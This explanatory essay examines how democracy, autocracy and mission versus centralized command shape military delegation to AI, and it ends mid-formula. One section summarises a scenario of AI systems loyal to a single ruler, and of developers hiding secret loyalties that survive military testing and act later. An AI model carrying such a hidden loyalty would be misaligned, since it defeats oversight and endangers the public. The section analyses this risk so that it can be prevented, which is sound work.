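# How regime type and command centralization shape willingness to hand military decisions to AI

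## What delegation, regime type and centralized command mean

Armed forces delegate part of the work of fighting to machines, including finding and ranking targets, choosing routes, timing shots and sometimes deciding to fire. How much they delegate differs between states and between forces within one state. Political scientists have tried to explain these differences by regime type, reasoning that a ruler who fears his own officers will treat machines differently from a government that answers to voters. Students of military doctrine have looked at how an army commands its people, and whether superiors prescribe each move or let subordinates choose how to achieve a goal. The two explanations overlap and are easy to confuse.

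A missile battery guarding an airbase may have a computer that can distinguish incoming missiles from aircraft and a launcher with an automatic mode. When the mode is off, a crew member must approve each shot, which may take too long against a fast missile. Turning it on creates the risk that the battery will shoot down a friendly aircraft before anyone in the crew understands what the screen shows. An army may let the battery commander decide whether to turn it on, or reserve that decision for a headquarters two levels up.

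### Degrees of delegation

Delegation here means letting a machine take a step in a decision that a person would otherwise take, whether or not a person can still stop it. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, in *Automation* (2003), defines automation in much the same way, as a device independently doing a job that a human used to do. The battery shows four degrees of it:

1. The machine informs or recommends. The computer marks a track as a probable missile, and a person decides what to do. Software of this kind is decision support.
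2. The machine acts after approval. The launcher has aimed and waits for someone to press the button.
3. The machine acts unless someone stops it. The launcher fires by itself while the crew watches and can halt it.
4. The machine acts alone, and nobody can intervene.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the defence analysts Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explain the usual labels for the upper three: human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The person on the loop has less power than the phrase suggests. They can stop future firing but not a missile already in the air, according to Popular Science's article on the work, *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*.

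An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition, the battery becomes one when the commander switches on the automatic mode, supervised or not. Scharre and Horowitz used a narrower definition. They counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences for bases and vehicles, but held that autonomous weapons for the most part did not yet exist, because a definition that included so much existing equipment would miss what worried people about future weapons. Eleven years later, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on the term. The claim that one country "has" autonomous weapons and another does not is therefore not very informative unless it also specifies the degree of delegation and the task.

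In practice, the difference between approving a shot and merely being able to stop it can also become unclear. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, where an operator misses a danger because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, where an operator follows a wrong recommendation although other instruments contradict it. A crew member who approves every shot within a second or two still formally makes the decision but has left most of it to the machine. People may also refuse a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even where it does better than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Two crews using the same console under the same written rule can therefore delegate quite different amounts of the decision.

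The four degrees describe only the relation between person and machine, not the task being delegated. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both work with the human out of the loop, and both use very simple switches. The two devices differ in the task they perform. A drone may find its own route while a person picks its target, and a system that fires by itself at incoming rockets is very different from one that could launch a nuclear missile by itself. Comparing two states fairly means holding the task constant. The mine also shows that delegation does not require an intelligent machine, so the automatic equipment of the Cold War counts as evidence on a question that people now ask about AI.

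A launcher that fires by itself still works within limits that somebody chose, such as which area to watch, how certain the software must be before it labels an object a missile, and what it must never fire at. If the battery commander sets those limits, the decision stays close to the launcher, but it moves to headquarters if headquarters sets them and the crew cannot change them. Automatic firing can therefore reduce the crew's control while increasing that of the general or the ruler. Manufacturers can hold some of this power too. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

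### Measuring regime type

Regime type means how far citizens choose and constrain their state's rulers, on a range from democracy to autocracy. Statistical work relies mainly on two datasets. The older, Polity, gives each state a yearly score from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy, based on how the chief executive comes to office, what limits the executive faces and how open political competition is. Researchers commonly treat a score of 6 or more as democratic. Polity's main series ends in 2018.

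The other dataset, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), comes from the University of Gothenburg and draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines electoral democracy (free and fair elections, free speech and freedom to organize) with the restraints that legislatures, courts and civil liberties place on the executive. A related measure sorts states into four categories. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom or fairness. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has those restraints on the executive.

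*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses this classification to count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It lists the United States and Israel as electoral democracies, Russia and Ukraine as electoral autocracies, and China and Vietnam as closed autocracies. Measurement error could put several countries on either side of the line between democracy and autocracy, and the true number of democracies might be anywhere from 74 to 95. Historical cases should be classified by their scores at the time. Iraq counts as an electoral autocracy today, but that classification does not necessarily apply to Iraq under Saddam Hussein.

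A classification that puts Ukraine and Russia in one category is coarse. A single overall score also hides the fact that elections and restraints on the executive can change separately. Nord and colleagues report that the measure of legislative constraints in the United States lost a third of its value in 2025 alone, while the electoral components held steady. If a legislature's power to ask questions limits military delegation, the measure of legislative constraints matters and the overall label may mislead.

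The scores also omit much of what political scientists think drives how governments treat their armies, such as whether a ruler expects a coup, whether party officials sit beside commanders in each unit, and how closely a parliament inspects weapons programmes. A junta, a personal dictatorship and a one-party state with orderly succession can all score near the bottom, though their rulers have very different reasons to fear their own officers.

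### Two styles of command

In centralized command, superiors keep the main decisions and prescribe how subordinates act. In mission command, superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. An earlier U.S. Army manual (2012) called the two "detailed command" and "mission command". Captain Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer who taught Americans about mission command in the 1930s, explained that a commander receives a mission and "how it shall be carried out is his problem" (quoted in Small Wars Journal).

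The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) justifies delegating decisions this way on the grounds that no single person knows enough in battle to make every important decision, or can keep up with the number of them, and that the officer on the spot often sees more than the staff. The method requires competent subordinates, mutual trust, a shared understanding of the situation and superiors who accept risk. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine soldiers one day stating their intent to a swarm of drones in the same way.

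The style is called *Auftragstaktik* in German, and its history is less straightforward than its admirers tend to suggest. American doctrine traces it to the Prussian reforms that followed defeat by Napoleon. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, follows German research that dates its start to 1858, when Prussia's prince regent issued an order against "premature intervention by superiors". Conservative officers resisted for decades because they feared that infantry attacks, already hard to coordinate under modern rifle fire, would fall apart if each junior leader improvised. The field manual of 1888 favored independence, and the word *Auftragstaktik* appeared in print only in the following decade.

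Practice fell short of the manual. Stahel reports that a study by Marco Sigg of three German divisions in the Second World War, fighting mostly on the defensive in the east, found little independent action at the lower levels. Radio, together with a habit of leading from the front, let senior officers direct their juniors closely. This new technology made subordinates' independence look less necessary to their superiors. At the top, generals used their freedom to go well beyond their orders. A German training document of 1944 put the proper share of deviation from orders at 5 per cent.

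No army's command is fully centralized or fully decentralized all the time. The 2019 American manual recommends tight control for an air assault or a river crossing under fire, where many units must act together, and loose control for a pursuit. Air-defence crews generally work under tighter control than infantry, to keep them from shooting at friendly aircraft. Command style can differ between two units of the same army on the same day, whereas regime type describes a whole state.

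### Where the two come apart

Democracies and autocracies have each used both mission command and centralized command. The grid provisionally places the forces whose records are most relevant to the question, along with two older armies.

| | Mission command | Centralized command |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | US Army, by doctrine; Israel's ground forces, by reputation | US nuclear launch; US air defence, in part; the French army of 1940 |
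| **Autocracy** | The Prussian and German army under the monarchy and under Hitler, in part | The Soviet Union and Russia; China; Iraq under Saddam Hussein; North Vietnam |

The Prussian army invented mission command under a monarchy, and the German army kept some of it under Hitler's dictatorship. The French Third Republic was a democracy, but it trained its army for a "methodical battle" that higher headquarters ran to a timetable. The United States appears twice in its row because its army urges captains to improvise, while only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons.

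Ukraine fits none of the four cells well. V-Dem counts it as an autocracy, and by the end of 2025 it had held no national election since Russia's full-scale invasion, but Ukrainians voted out a sitting president in 2019. Its army combines Soviet habits with methods learned from NATO instructors and from its own volunteers.

The cell for autocracies with mission command contains no present-day force, so a difference between China and the United States could come from regime type, centralized command, or both. China may one day provide a test if it adopts mission command. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, found that some Chinese military researchers argue for mission command on grounds of speed, although Beijing strongly prefers political control through centralized command. They expect uneven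 adoption and think frontline units may end up with autonomy "in name only".

### The principal-agent problem

Both explanations rest on the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and whom you cannot fully observe, to do what you want. For example, a homeowner pays a builder by the day and is away at work while the builder puts up a wall. If the wall goes up slowly, the homeowner cannot tell whether the ground was hard or the builder took long breaks. Economists call the homeowner the principal and the builder the agent. The problem arises when the agent both knows more than the principal and wants something different, and it mostly goes away if either condition is missing.

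Principals can pick agents who share their aims, watch them, reward and punish them, or give them instructions so narrow that they have little left to decide. Each remedy has drawbacks, and narrow instructions do the most harm where the agent's knowledge matters most, as in battle. Centralized command relies mainly on watching and narrow instructions, while mission command relies on selecting and training people until they want roughly what their superiors want. An armed force has a chain of these relationships, from citizens or party leaders through a general staff down to the crew of a battery, and what principals fear differs by level. A dictator may worry most that the agent will overthrow him, while voters may worry that the government they elected will misuse the army.

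Delegating to a machine changes the problem of delegation but doesn't remove it. A launcher has no career, faction or family ties to the opposition, which is one reason a ruler who distrusts his officers might prefer it. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks interprets Xi Jinping's purges of Chinese commanders and his military's turn to AI as two responses to the same distrust. But the ruler then depends on new people, such as the engineers who wrote the launcher's software and the technicians who maintain it, and may find them harder to monitor than a colonel. Punishment also doesn't work on a machine. The US Air Force officer Cody Nichols (2026) observes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that a person who fails can face retraining, dismissal or prison, but a failed AI agent has no career to end, so the commander who fielded it must also answer for its share of the failure. The US Army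 manual already holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

### Willingness, ability and practice

Most of the available evidence shows what states own or announce, not how willing they are to delegate. An army may leave a decision with its soldiers because it distrusts machines, or because it has no machine that could do the job. A poor state may automate as far as its foreign supplier's equipment allows. The 30 countries that Scharre and Horowitz counted had acquired automatic defences against attacks too fast for a human to respond to, so the tally may reflect the threats those countries faced more than their politics. It also doesn't show how often anyone switches the automatic mode on. Better evidence would come from forces that have the same automatic mode and face similar danger but give different orders about using it, though such cases are rare.

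Official statements can mislead in either direction. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop, but the directive they have in mind contains no such rule. Claims about command style also deserve caution. The historian Jonathan Boff observes that many militaries say they use mission command and asks how many actually do.

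Secrecy also skews the comparison. Democracies tend to publish their directives and debate them openly, and journalists and courts uncover some of what happens in practice. Outsiders studying autocracies often have to rely on military journals and parade speeches, which are much better evidence of ambitions than of orders. An autocracy can therefore look more willing to hand decisions to AI than it is, because it publicizes its ambitions but not its hesitations.

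## Why a distrustful ruler might prefer machines, and why a democracy might too

Arguments linking regime type to automation start with what rulers fear from the people who fight for them. A dictator may fear that his officers will arrest him. An elected government has less reason to fear this, but its generals may quietly obstruct its policy, and its voters may turn against a war as casualties rise. Machines could ease some of these fears but would create others.

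### Officers who shirk and officers who rebel

The political scientist Peter Feaver applied the principal-agent problem to armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003) and called the result agency theory. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether the theory suits African states, describes civilian leaders as the principals and the military as their agent. Officers "work" when they diligently do what the civilians want, and "shirk" when they pursue something else, however energetically. A general who exaggerates the cost of an intervention because he dislikes the idea is shirking. He may be right about the intervention, but Feaver holds that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong".

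Officers decide whether to shirk by guessing whether civilians will notice and punish them. Feaver did not take punishment for granted, as economists usually do, because a government has to be careful about punishing people with guns, and some attempts to do so have triggered coups.

The best-known American cases stopped well short of that. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines Douglas MacArthur's insubordination under President Truman during the Korean War and Colin Powell's success in blocking President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Machines would not have helped Clinton, because his dispute with Powell was about policy and did not involve whether troops would fire when ordered to.

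Civilians can control officers by choosing like-minded ones, keeping their instructions narrow, offering more autonomy as a reward, or taking authority back. They can investigate through audits and public hearings, which Feaver calls "police patrols", or rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to raise the alarm. The more resources monitoring takes, the less closely civilians are likely to watch, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. New technology can make monitoring easier. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect officers to lose their autonomy as presidents become better able to monitor them. A government that distrusts its officers can therefore use technology to supervise them instead of replacing them, so an army may use a lot of advanced software but delegate very few decisions to it.

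Feaver doubted that his theory would fit countries at real risk of a coup unless it was changed significantly, because it assumes that officers accept civilians' right to punish them. *Agency Theory* argues that it still fits as long as the civilian government is real, because civilians and officers bargain and manoeuvre in the same way, and outside bodies such as the African Union can do some of the punishing. Those bodies have had modest success. The African Union acted against Mauritania after the 2005 coup but did not reverse it. A ruler who cannot count on punishing disobedience has to make it difficult for officers to disobey in the first place.

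This is the purpose of coup-proofing, which means arranging armed forces so that they cannot overthrow the ruler, often at a cost in fighting power. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, traces the cost through four areas of military life:

- **Promotion.** The ruler favours loyal officers and holds back those who have proved themselves in battle, because soldiers might follow them in a plot.
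- **Training.** He restricts large exercises and live firing, especially near the capital, since an exercise is a good pretext for moving troops.
- **Command.** He keeps even tactical decisions at the top, moves officers between posts before they form bonds with their units, and may control important units outside the normal chain.
- **Information.** He discourages officers from talking to one another, and they learn not to send bad news upward.

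Her examples include Iraq for much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina under the junta of 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. Some of these habits persist in Russia, where promotion still depends heavily on patronage and bribery, according to Washington Monthly (2026).

A ruler may accept these drawbacks even with a strong enemy across the border because a coup happens so quickly. Protests, insurgencies and most invasions leave a government some time to recover from a mistake, but a leader who underestimates a coup rarely gets a second chance. A foreign threat can still outweigh the fear of a coup. Talmadge notes that Stalin moved towards more conventional military practices as Nazi Germany became the greatest threat to his rule.

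Fear of coups also varies widely among autocracies. A personal dictatorship is fragile because a rival needs to remove only one man and perhaps his immediate circle. A junta's own seizure of power shows others how to do it. One-party states with strong institutions may fear coups as little as stable democracies do. Talmadge lists North Vietnam with Israel and the United States among forces close to her ideal of merit-based promotion, realistic training and decentralized command. This makes it doubtful that North Vietnam's army as a whole belongs with the centralized ones, regardless of how its air-defence crews operated.

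### The autocrat's two motives

A ruler who has weakened his officers to protect himself from a coup might hope to regain some fighting power from machines, which cannot conspire against him. But he also wants to keep decisions to himself, and delegating them to a machine looks like giving them up.

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that autocrats distrust their populations and often their armed forces. They may be sceptical of AI at first because they want to centralize the use of force. But a fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime, while a few loyalists could run large robotic units from command posts the regime controls. Horowitz thinks that, all else being equal, autocrats' distrust of their own people could lead them to increasingly embrace AI.

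This argument's weak point is that it can explain either outcome. If a dictator rejects automation, the explanation is that he wants central control; if he adopts it, the explanation is that he distrusts his soldiers. Horowitz partly avoids this problem by suggesting that scepticism comes first and acceptance follows as the machines improve, but he does not say how good they must become.

The two motives also conflict less than they seem to, because weapons that fire automatically within limits set by headquarters can strengthen the ruler's control. An autocrat should object mainly to machines that behave in ways he did not foresee, or that junior officers can switch on by their own authority.

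In Horowitz's picture of loyalists at consoles, people may still make every decision. Remote control lets a ruler replace unreliable pilots without delegating anything to software. Delegation begins when the ruler has too few loyalists to steer every vehicle, or when an enemy jams the link between operators and vehicles. The argument is therefore a more direct reason to expect uninhabited weapons than autonomous ones.

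Counterbalancing is another obstacle. Many autocrats keep several armed organizations, such as a regular army and a separate guard, so that no single commander can seize the state. Talmadge cites research by Erica De Bruin, which found that counterweights make coups less likely to succeed but do not reduce the number of attempts. A network that runs all robotic units from one command post would remove this protection, since whoever took the post would control every unit.

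Horowitz acknowledges the difficulty and adds that Leninist regimes such as China tend not to divide their forces in this way, so they should be even more prone to centralize through AI. Talmadge's reasoning about one-party states, however, suggests that if strong party institutions make coups unlikely, China's leaders have less to gain from replacing soldiers, even if they face fewer organizational barriers to doing so. Which effect is larger depends on how secure the leaders feel, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Horowitz extends the argument to nuclear forces, where he thinks autocrats may accept more dangerous uses of AI.

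Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, predicted more bluntly that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as weaknesses, Breaking Defense reported. His evidence was a Soviet design for a completely automatic system to find and strike targets. Work was also promoting an American strategy of "human-machine teaming". *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) presented this strategy as relying on the one advantage China could not copy, the American people. In Nextgov's *Pentagon wants to go all-in on automation* (2015), Work predicted that technically skilled people raised in a democracy would beat those raised under an authoritarian regime. This contrast suited the strategy he was promoting, and one Soviet design is weak evidence about authoritarian regimes in general.

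A coup-proofed army might also use machines badly. Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups discourage technical expertise. She disputes an older view, which she attributes to James Quinlivan, that such rulers encourage it because skilled officers understand how risky a coup would be. If she is right, the rulers with the strongest motive to automate may have the fewest people able to run the equipment. Officers who hide bad news would also give the software false reports, which would increase its errors.

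### Why a democracy might want machines

Democracies have their own reasons to take people out of combat. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) observed that most states then known to own larger drones were democracies. They attributed this to democracies caring more than other states about cost, casualties and law.

Elected leaders need money for public goods that help them win the next election, and parliaments, auditors and the press look for waste. Drones seemed cheap because they need no life-support systems and their operators cost less to train than fighter pilots.

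Casualties matter most in wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions. A democratic public will accept heavy losses when national survival is at stake, but it turns against a lesser war if soldiers seem to be dying for nothing. The government may then have to stop before it has achieved its aim. Sauer and Schörnig call this danger the casualty trap. Governments can shift the risk to others by hiring private military companies or supporting local allies from the air, but both have produced mixed results.

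The legal argument is that drones' precision helps forces comply with the law of armed conflict, which requires them to distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid disproportionate harm. A drone can wait for hours until civilians have left, and it can fly low because no pilot is on board. NATO pilots over the former Yugoslavia had to stay above a minimum height to avoid Serbian fire, which made their bombing less accurate.

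Sauer and Schörnig doubted some of these promises. A single Predator or Reaper drone could need as many as 170 people to launch, control, recover and repair it and to handle its images, so the savings were uncertain. Strikes on the border of Afghanistan and Pakistan harmed more civilians than the advocates of precision had hoped. But the theory requires only that democratic leaders believed the promises when they bought the drones.

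They also considered whether rich countries, most of which are democracies, buy drones because they can afford them. They answered that even the United States has to choose which weapons to buy. In 2004 its army cancelled the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, and turned to drones that were slower and easier to detect. The example shows that technology alone did not determine the choice. It cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth, because the United States is both rich and democratic and the example includes no rich autocracy for comparison.

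A larger gap in the argument lies between using unmanned weapons and delegating decisions to them. A remotely piloted drone already keeps the pilot out of danger, so fear of casualties gives a government no further reason to let the drone choose its own targets. Sauer and Schörnig argued that once automated forces react in moments, a human who intervenes becomes a handicap, and every side has an overwhelming incentive to take humans out of the decision. But that incentive would apply to any state in a fast war, including a dictatorship, so the specifically democratic part of their argument explains why a state would buy drones but not why it would make them autonomous. Cost may be a partial exception, since software that lets one operator supervise several aircraft saves on salaries, and democracies are supposed to care more about that expense.

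### Whether courts, press and law hold democracies back

The institutions that make casualties politically damaging might also slow delegation to AI. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a nested delegation from public to government to military, and letting software take over part of a decision adds another step. Legislators can hold hearings about that step, journalists can report on it, and courts can ask who is responsible for an unlawful death.

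It is especially hard to settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sauer and Schörnig discuss the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that a just war requires someone who can answer for each killing. If a machine acts in ways that neither its designer nor its commander could foresee, punishing either of them would be unfair. Others reply that the commanding officer remains responsible, which is close to the US Army manual's position. A democracy that took Sparrow's argument seriously could buy many remotely piloted drones but refuse to let them select targets.

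Research on the laws of war offers some support for this view of democracies. According to work that Sauer and Schörnig cite, democracies comply more fully once they have ratified a treaty. The same literature finds that their restraint weakens when they are losing or when the enemy breaks the rules first. A democracy fighting for survival might therefore delegate as readily as its opponent.

Unmanned weapons may also weaken the checks themselves. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that it did not need authorization from Congress, in part because no American ground forces were involved and no American lives were at risk. If a legislature's power over war depends on soldiers being in danger, unmanned weapons reduce that power. Sauer and Schörnig feared that democracies would become readier to start wars against non-democracies, and they looked to public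 debate as a remedy. But the public may not know what to debate because, as Horowitz points out, nobody can directly observe how much autonomy a system has, and a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one whose targets are chosen by a person.

### Whether a machine can be loyal

The strongest attraction of AI for a would-be dictator might be a force that obeys him personally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns of this possibility, including for established democracies. Dictators have always needed people to fight and administer for them, and those people have sometimes refused illegal or immoral orders. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to one person.

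A ruler could reach that point without openly breaking the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile power rushes to buy robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to insist that the robots obey him. Developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict. He might not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

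The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, capabilities that Forethought described as far beyond the systems of April 2025. A missile battery that fires by itself only frees the ruler from depending on one crew for one task, and the ruler would still need soldiers to arrest ministers or hold a television station.

Even a very capable machine would leave the ruler dependent on the people who build and maintain it. Forethought warns that developers could give a system a secret loyalty to themselves or someone else, and that the system might pass the army's tests and act on that loyalty only later. An outsider with superior hacking tools might take control of many systems at once. A ruler who buys from a private company also has to worry about its executives.

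Officers who plan a coup must recruit others, and anyone they approach may inform on them. A hidden instruction in shared software, by contrast, is already in every copy, so the ruler could lose a whole force at once. Such sabotage may be less likely than disobedience but far more damaging when it happens.

The ruler could respond by coup-proofing his engineers: promoting the loyal over the able, keeping teams from sharing information, and buying from rival suppliers so that no single one could disable everything. Forethought recommends a similar spread of suppliers to democracies, along with a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A dictator would be unlikely to adopt that rule for himself. Less able engineers and isolated teams would probably also produce worse software, much as coup-proofed armies tend to fight worse.

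### An invented example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A ruler must decide whether a crew or a machine should make the firing decisions at a missile battery near his capital. He considers these chances and costs:

- *d* is the chance that the crew disobeys, and *D* is what disobedience would cost him.
- *k* is the chance of casualties among his own soldiers, and *K* is their cost to him.
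- *s* is the chance that someone sabotages the machine, and *S* is the cost of sabotage.
- *m* and *h* are the chances of machine error and human error, and *E* is the cost of an error.

The crew's expected cost is *dD + kK + hE*, and the machine's is *sS + mE*. The ruler prefers the machine when its expected cost is lower, which gives:

*dD + kK − sS > (m − h)E*

The left side is what the ruler gains by avoiding disobedience and casualties, minus the risk of sabotage. The right side is the harm from the machine's additional errors. In this example, *D* and *S* are each 100 and *E* is 50. The chance of sabotage is 2 per cent, and the error rate is 15 per cent for the machine and 5 per cent for the crew. Casualties have a value of zero unless the table gives another value.

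| Situation | Left side | Right side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted crew (*d* = 0.01) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 5 | People |
| Distrusted crew (*d* = 0.10) | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 | Machine |
| Distrusted crew and suspect engineers (*d* = 0.10, *s* = 0.06) | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 | People |
| Trusted crew and costly casualties (*d* = 0.01, *kK* = 8) | 1 + 8 − 2 = 7 | 5 | Machine |
| Trusted crew and a very fast attack (*d* = 0.01, *h* = 0.20) | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2.5 | Machine |

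If casualties are not a factor, the ruler switches to the machine when the chance of disobedience passes 7 per cent. If the chance of sabotage rises to 6 per cent, the threshold rises to 11 per cent. A dictator who distrusts his crew and an elected government that dreads casualties can both choose the machine, so an observer cannot infer the motive from the purchase alone. A government with neither worry also chooses it if attacks come so fast that people make more errors than the software.

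External danger can make a ruler favour either people or machines. Suppose war makes each error twice as harmful, so that *E* becomes 100. The ruler with the distrusted crew then compares 8 for people with 10 for the machine and goes back to people, because the machine's mistakes now do too much harm. If the machine were more accurate than the crew, the same danger would push him towards it.

The inequality leaves out the price of the equipment and treats the probabilities as independent. Coup-proofing would change several of them at once, since poorly trained officers make more errors and poor information makes the software worse. The inequality also compares only two options, a human crew and an autonomous machine. A distrustful ruler with secure communications might prefer remote control by a few loyalists, which would avoid both the crew's casualties and the machine's errors of judgement.

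### What would count as evidence

Each argument makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong, provided the comparison holds the task constant.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of soldiers | Autocrats who fear coups automate more than autocrats who feel secure, especially in units that could threaten them | Coup-fearing rulers own capable automatic systems but keep them switched off, or secure rulers automate more |
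| Desire for central control | Headquarters fixes the machine's limits and decides when crews may use automatic modes | Autocrats let junior officers set the limits and switch the modes on |
| Democratic aversion to casualties | Democracies adopt unmanned systems sooner, above all for wars of choice | Equally rich autocracies adopt them just as soon, or democracies show no more interest in wars of choice |
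| Democratic restraint | Democracies keep a person approving attacks, and tighten their rules after press reports or court cases | Democracies reduce human approval and face no effective objection |
| Loyalty to one person | Rulers replace people first in the forces that protect them, and watch engineers closely | Rulers leave their own protection to people while automating forces elsewhere |

The first two predictions can both be true of the same ruler. He might automate firing so that he no longer depends on soldiers, but keep sole control over when the weapons are switched on. Evidence about who sets the limits on the weapons is therefore more useful than evidence about how many there are.

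Four other explanations, including threat and time pressure, could produce similar patterns even if regime type had no effect. A state under frequent missile attack has good reason to buy automatic defences, whether it is a democracy or an autocracy. Time pressure is related but distinct, because a grave threat may develop slowly enough for people to handle. If either factor drives delegation, democracies and autocracies in the same danger should behave alike, and a given state should delegate more in fast engagements than in slow ones.

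Wealth, supply and timing all affect which weapons a government owns, so its arsenal may not show what it wants. Sauer and Schörnig thought that democracies would tend to innovate first because of their competitive civilian markets, and that authoritarian states could then copy proven designs and invest heavily in them. China based its first few drones on existing designs and by 2010 was displaying around 25 models at arms shows. An early count would therefore make democracies look keener on drones even if autocracies wanted them just as much. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who’ll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) cautioned that focusing on wealthy democracies could hide other trends.

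## Whether trusting subordinates makes it easier to trust machines

Two armies under the same kind of government may differ in how readily they hand decisions to AI because they differ in how much they trust their junior officers. An army that already lets captains decide how to fight may find it easy to let software decide too. Alternatively, a centralized army may automate more because software applies headquarters' rules without improvising. AI may also change the style of command, which both ideas assume is fixed. A general could use it to watch every platoon in real time and start directing it, or a platoon that has lost contact with the general could use its own software to work out what to do next.

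### What mission command requires

US Army doctrine calls for competent soldiers who trust and understand one another, superiors who tolerate risk, mission orders, a clear commander's intent and disciplined initiative, according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*. A mission order gives a subordinate a goal and the means to reach it but leaves the method open. The commander's intent is the purpose behind the goal. Disciplined initiative means acting on that purpose when the situation changes, without waiting for new orders.

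Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that a division can cross a river. She arrives to find the bridge destroyed and a usable ford two kilometres upstream. Guarding the ruined bridge would follow the order literally but wouldn't help the division cross. Under mission command, she is expected to hold the ford instead. According to the U.S. Army manual, the German tradition behind the doctrine went further and called for leaders to adapt to what they saw even if they violated earlier instructions.

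The army has not always lived up to this. General Townsend, who headed its training and doctrine command while it was rewriting the manual, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Part of the confusion came from the 2012 doctrine, which used the same term for a philosophy, a staff function and a system. Any test of whether trust in subordinates carries over to machines therefore has to look at what captains actually decide.

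### Whether a machine can work from intent

Jensen and Kwon make the most direct case that trust in subordinates can carry over to machines. They argue that officers understand a short order because they have studied the same battles and done the same exercises, so they fill in what it leaves out in the same way. They think a machine could do this too if it had enough of these reference points, which they want the army to collect as data. A soldier would state the objective, its purpose, and any limits and preferences. The software would return an estimate of whether the mission could succeed given the unit's readiness.

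If trust in subordinates carried over to machines, armies with mission command would be better prepared to delegate decisions to AI. Their officers already practise explaining what they want and leaving the method to others, and they accept that subordinates will sometimes fail.

A captain ordered to take a bridge may use a nearby ford instead if that serves the purpose of the order. A drone swarm given the same order might have data on hundreds of river crossings, but to take the ford it would have to abandon its stated task based on its own interpretation of that purpose. Armies call this initiative in a captain, but it could look like a malfunction in a weapon. An army may delegate to people because it trusts them to depart from orders sensibly, but that gives it no reason to delegate to a machine it doesn't trust in the same way.

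Commanders also have different grounds for trusting people and machines. A colonel learns to trust a captain by watching her work and knowing how she trained. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that past performance, reliability and transparency are not enough to evaluate AI systems that operate probabilistically and often opaquely. He would instead assess whether a system fits its environment well enough to support sound judgment. By that standard, a good record on one front is weak evidence that a system will perform well on the next. People also tend both to mistrust machines and to trust them too much, according to CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*.

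Accountability is a separate problem. The captain who takes the ford is accountable for that decision, and her superiors can give her freedom partly because they know who made it. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want human commanders to keep final authority and accountability when they use AI. In practice, responsibility may spread across the people who chose the data, built the software and acted on its output. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, describe the likely result as "everyone is responsible, and no one is". This would be a problem for any army, but a more serious one for an army that relies on junior leaders to take responsibility for their decisions.

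Mission command may even produce resistance to machines. Matei and Reed worry that soldiers will see AI tools as a threat to their judgment or autonomy. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects that tactical leaders under pressure may ignore the software's recommendations or modify its algorithms without permission. If so, mission command would lead to wide variation between units, with some captains handing much of the decision to the software and others not using it at all.

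### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay offer a way to work out which decisions each style of command would delegate. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that judgment becomes more valuable as machine learning makes prediction easier, because decisions need both.

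A drone's software might estimate the probability *p* that a truck is carrying rockets. Let *B* be the value of destroying a rocket truck and *C* the cost of destroying a civilian one. Firing is worthwhile when:

*pB > (1 − p)C*

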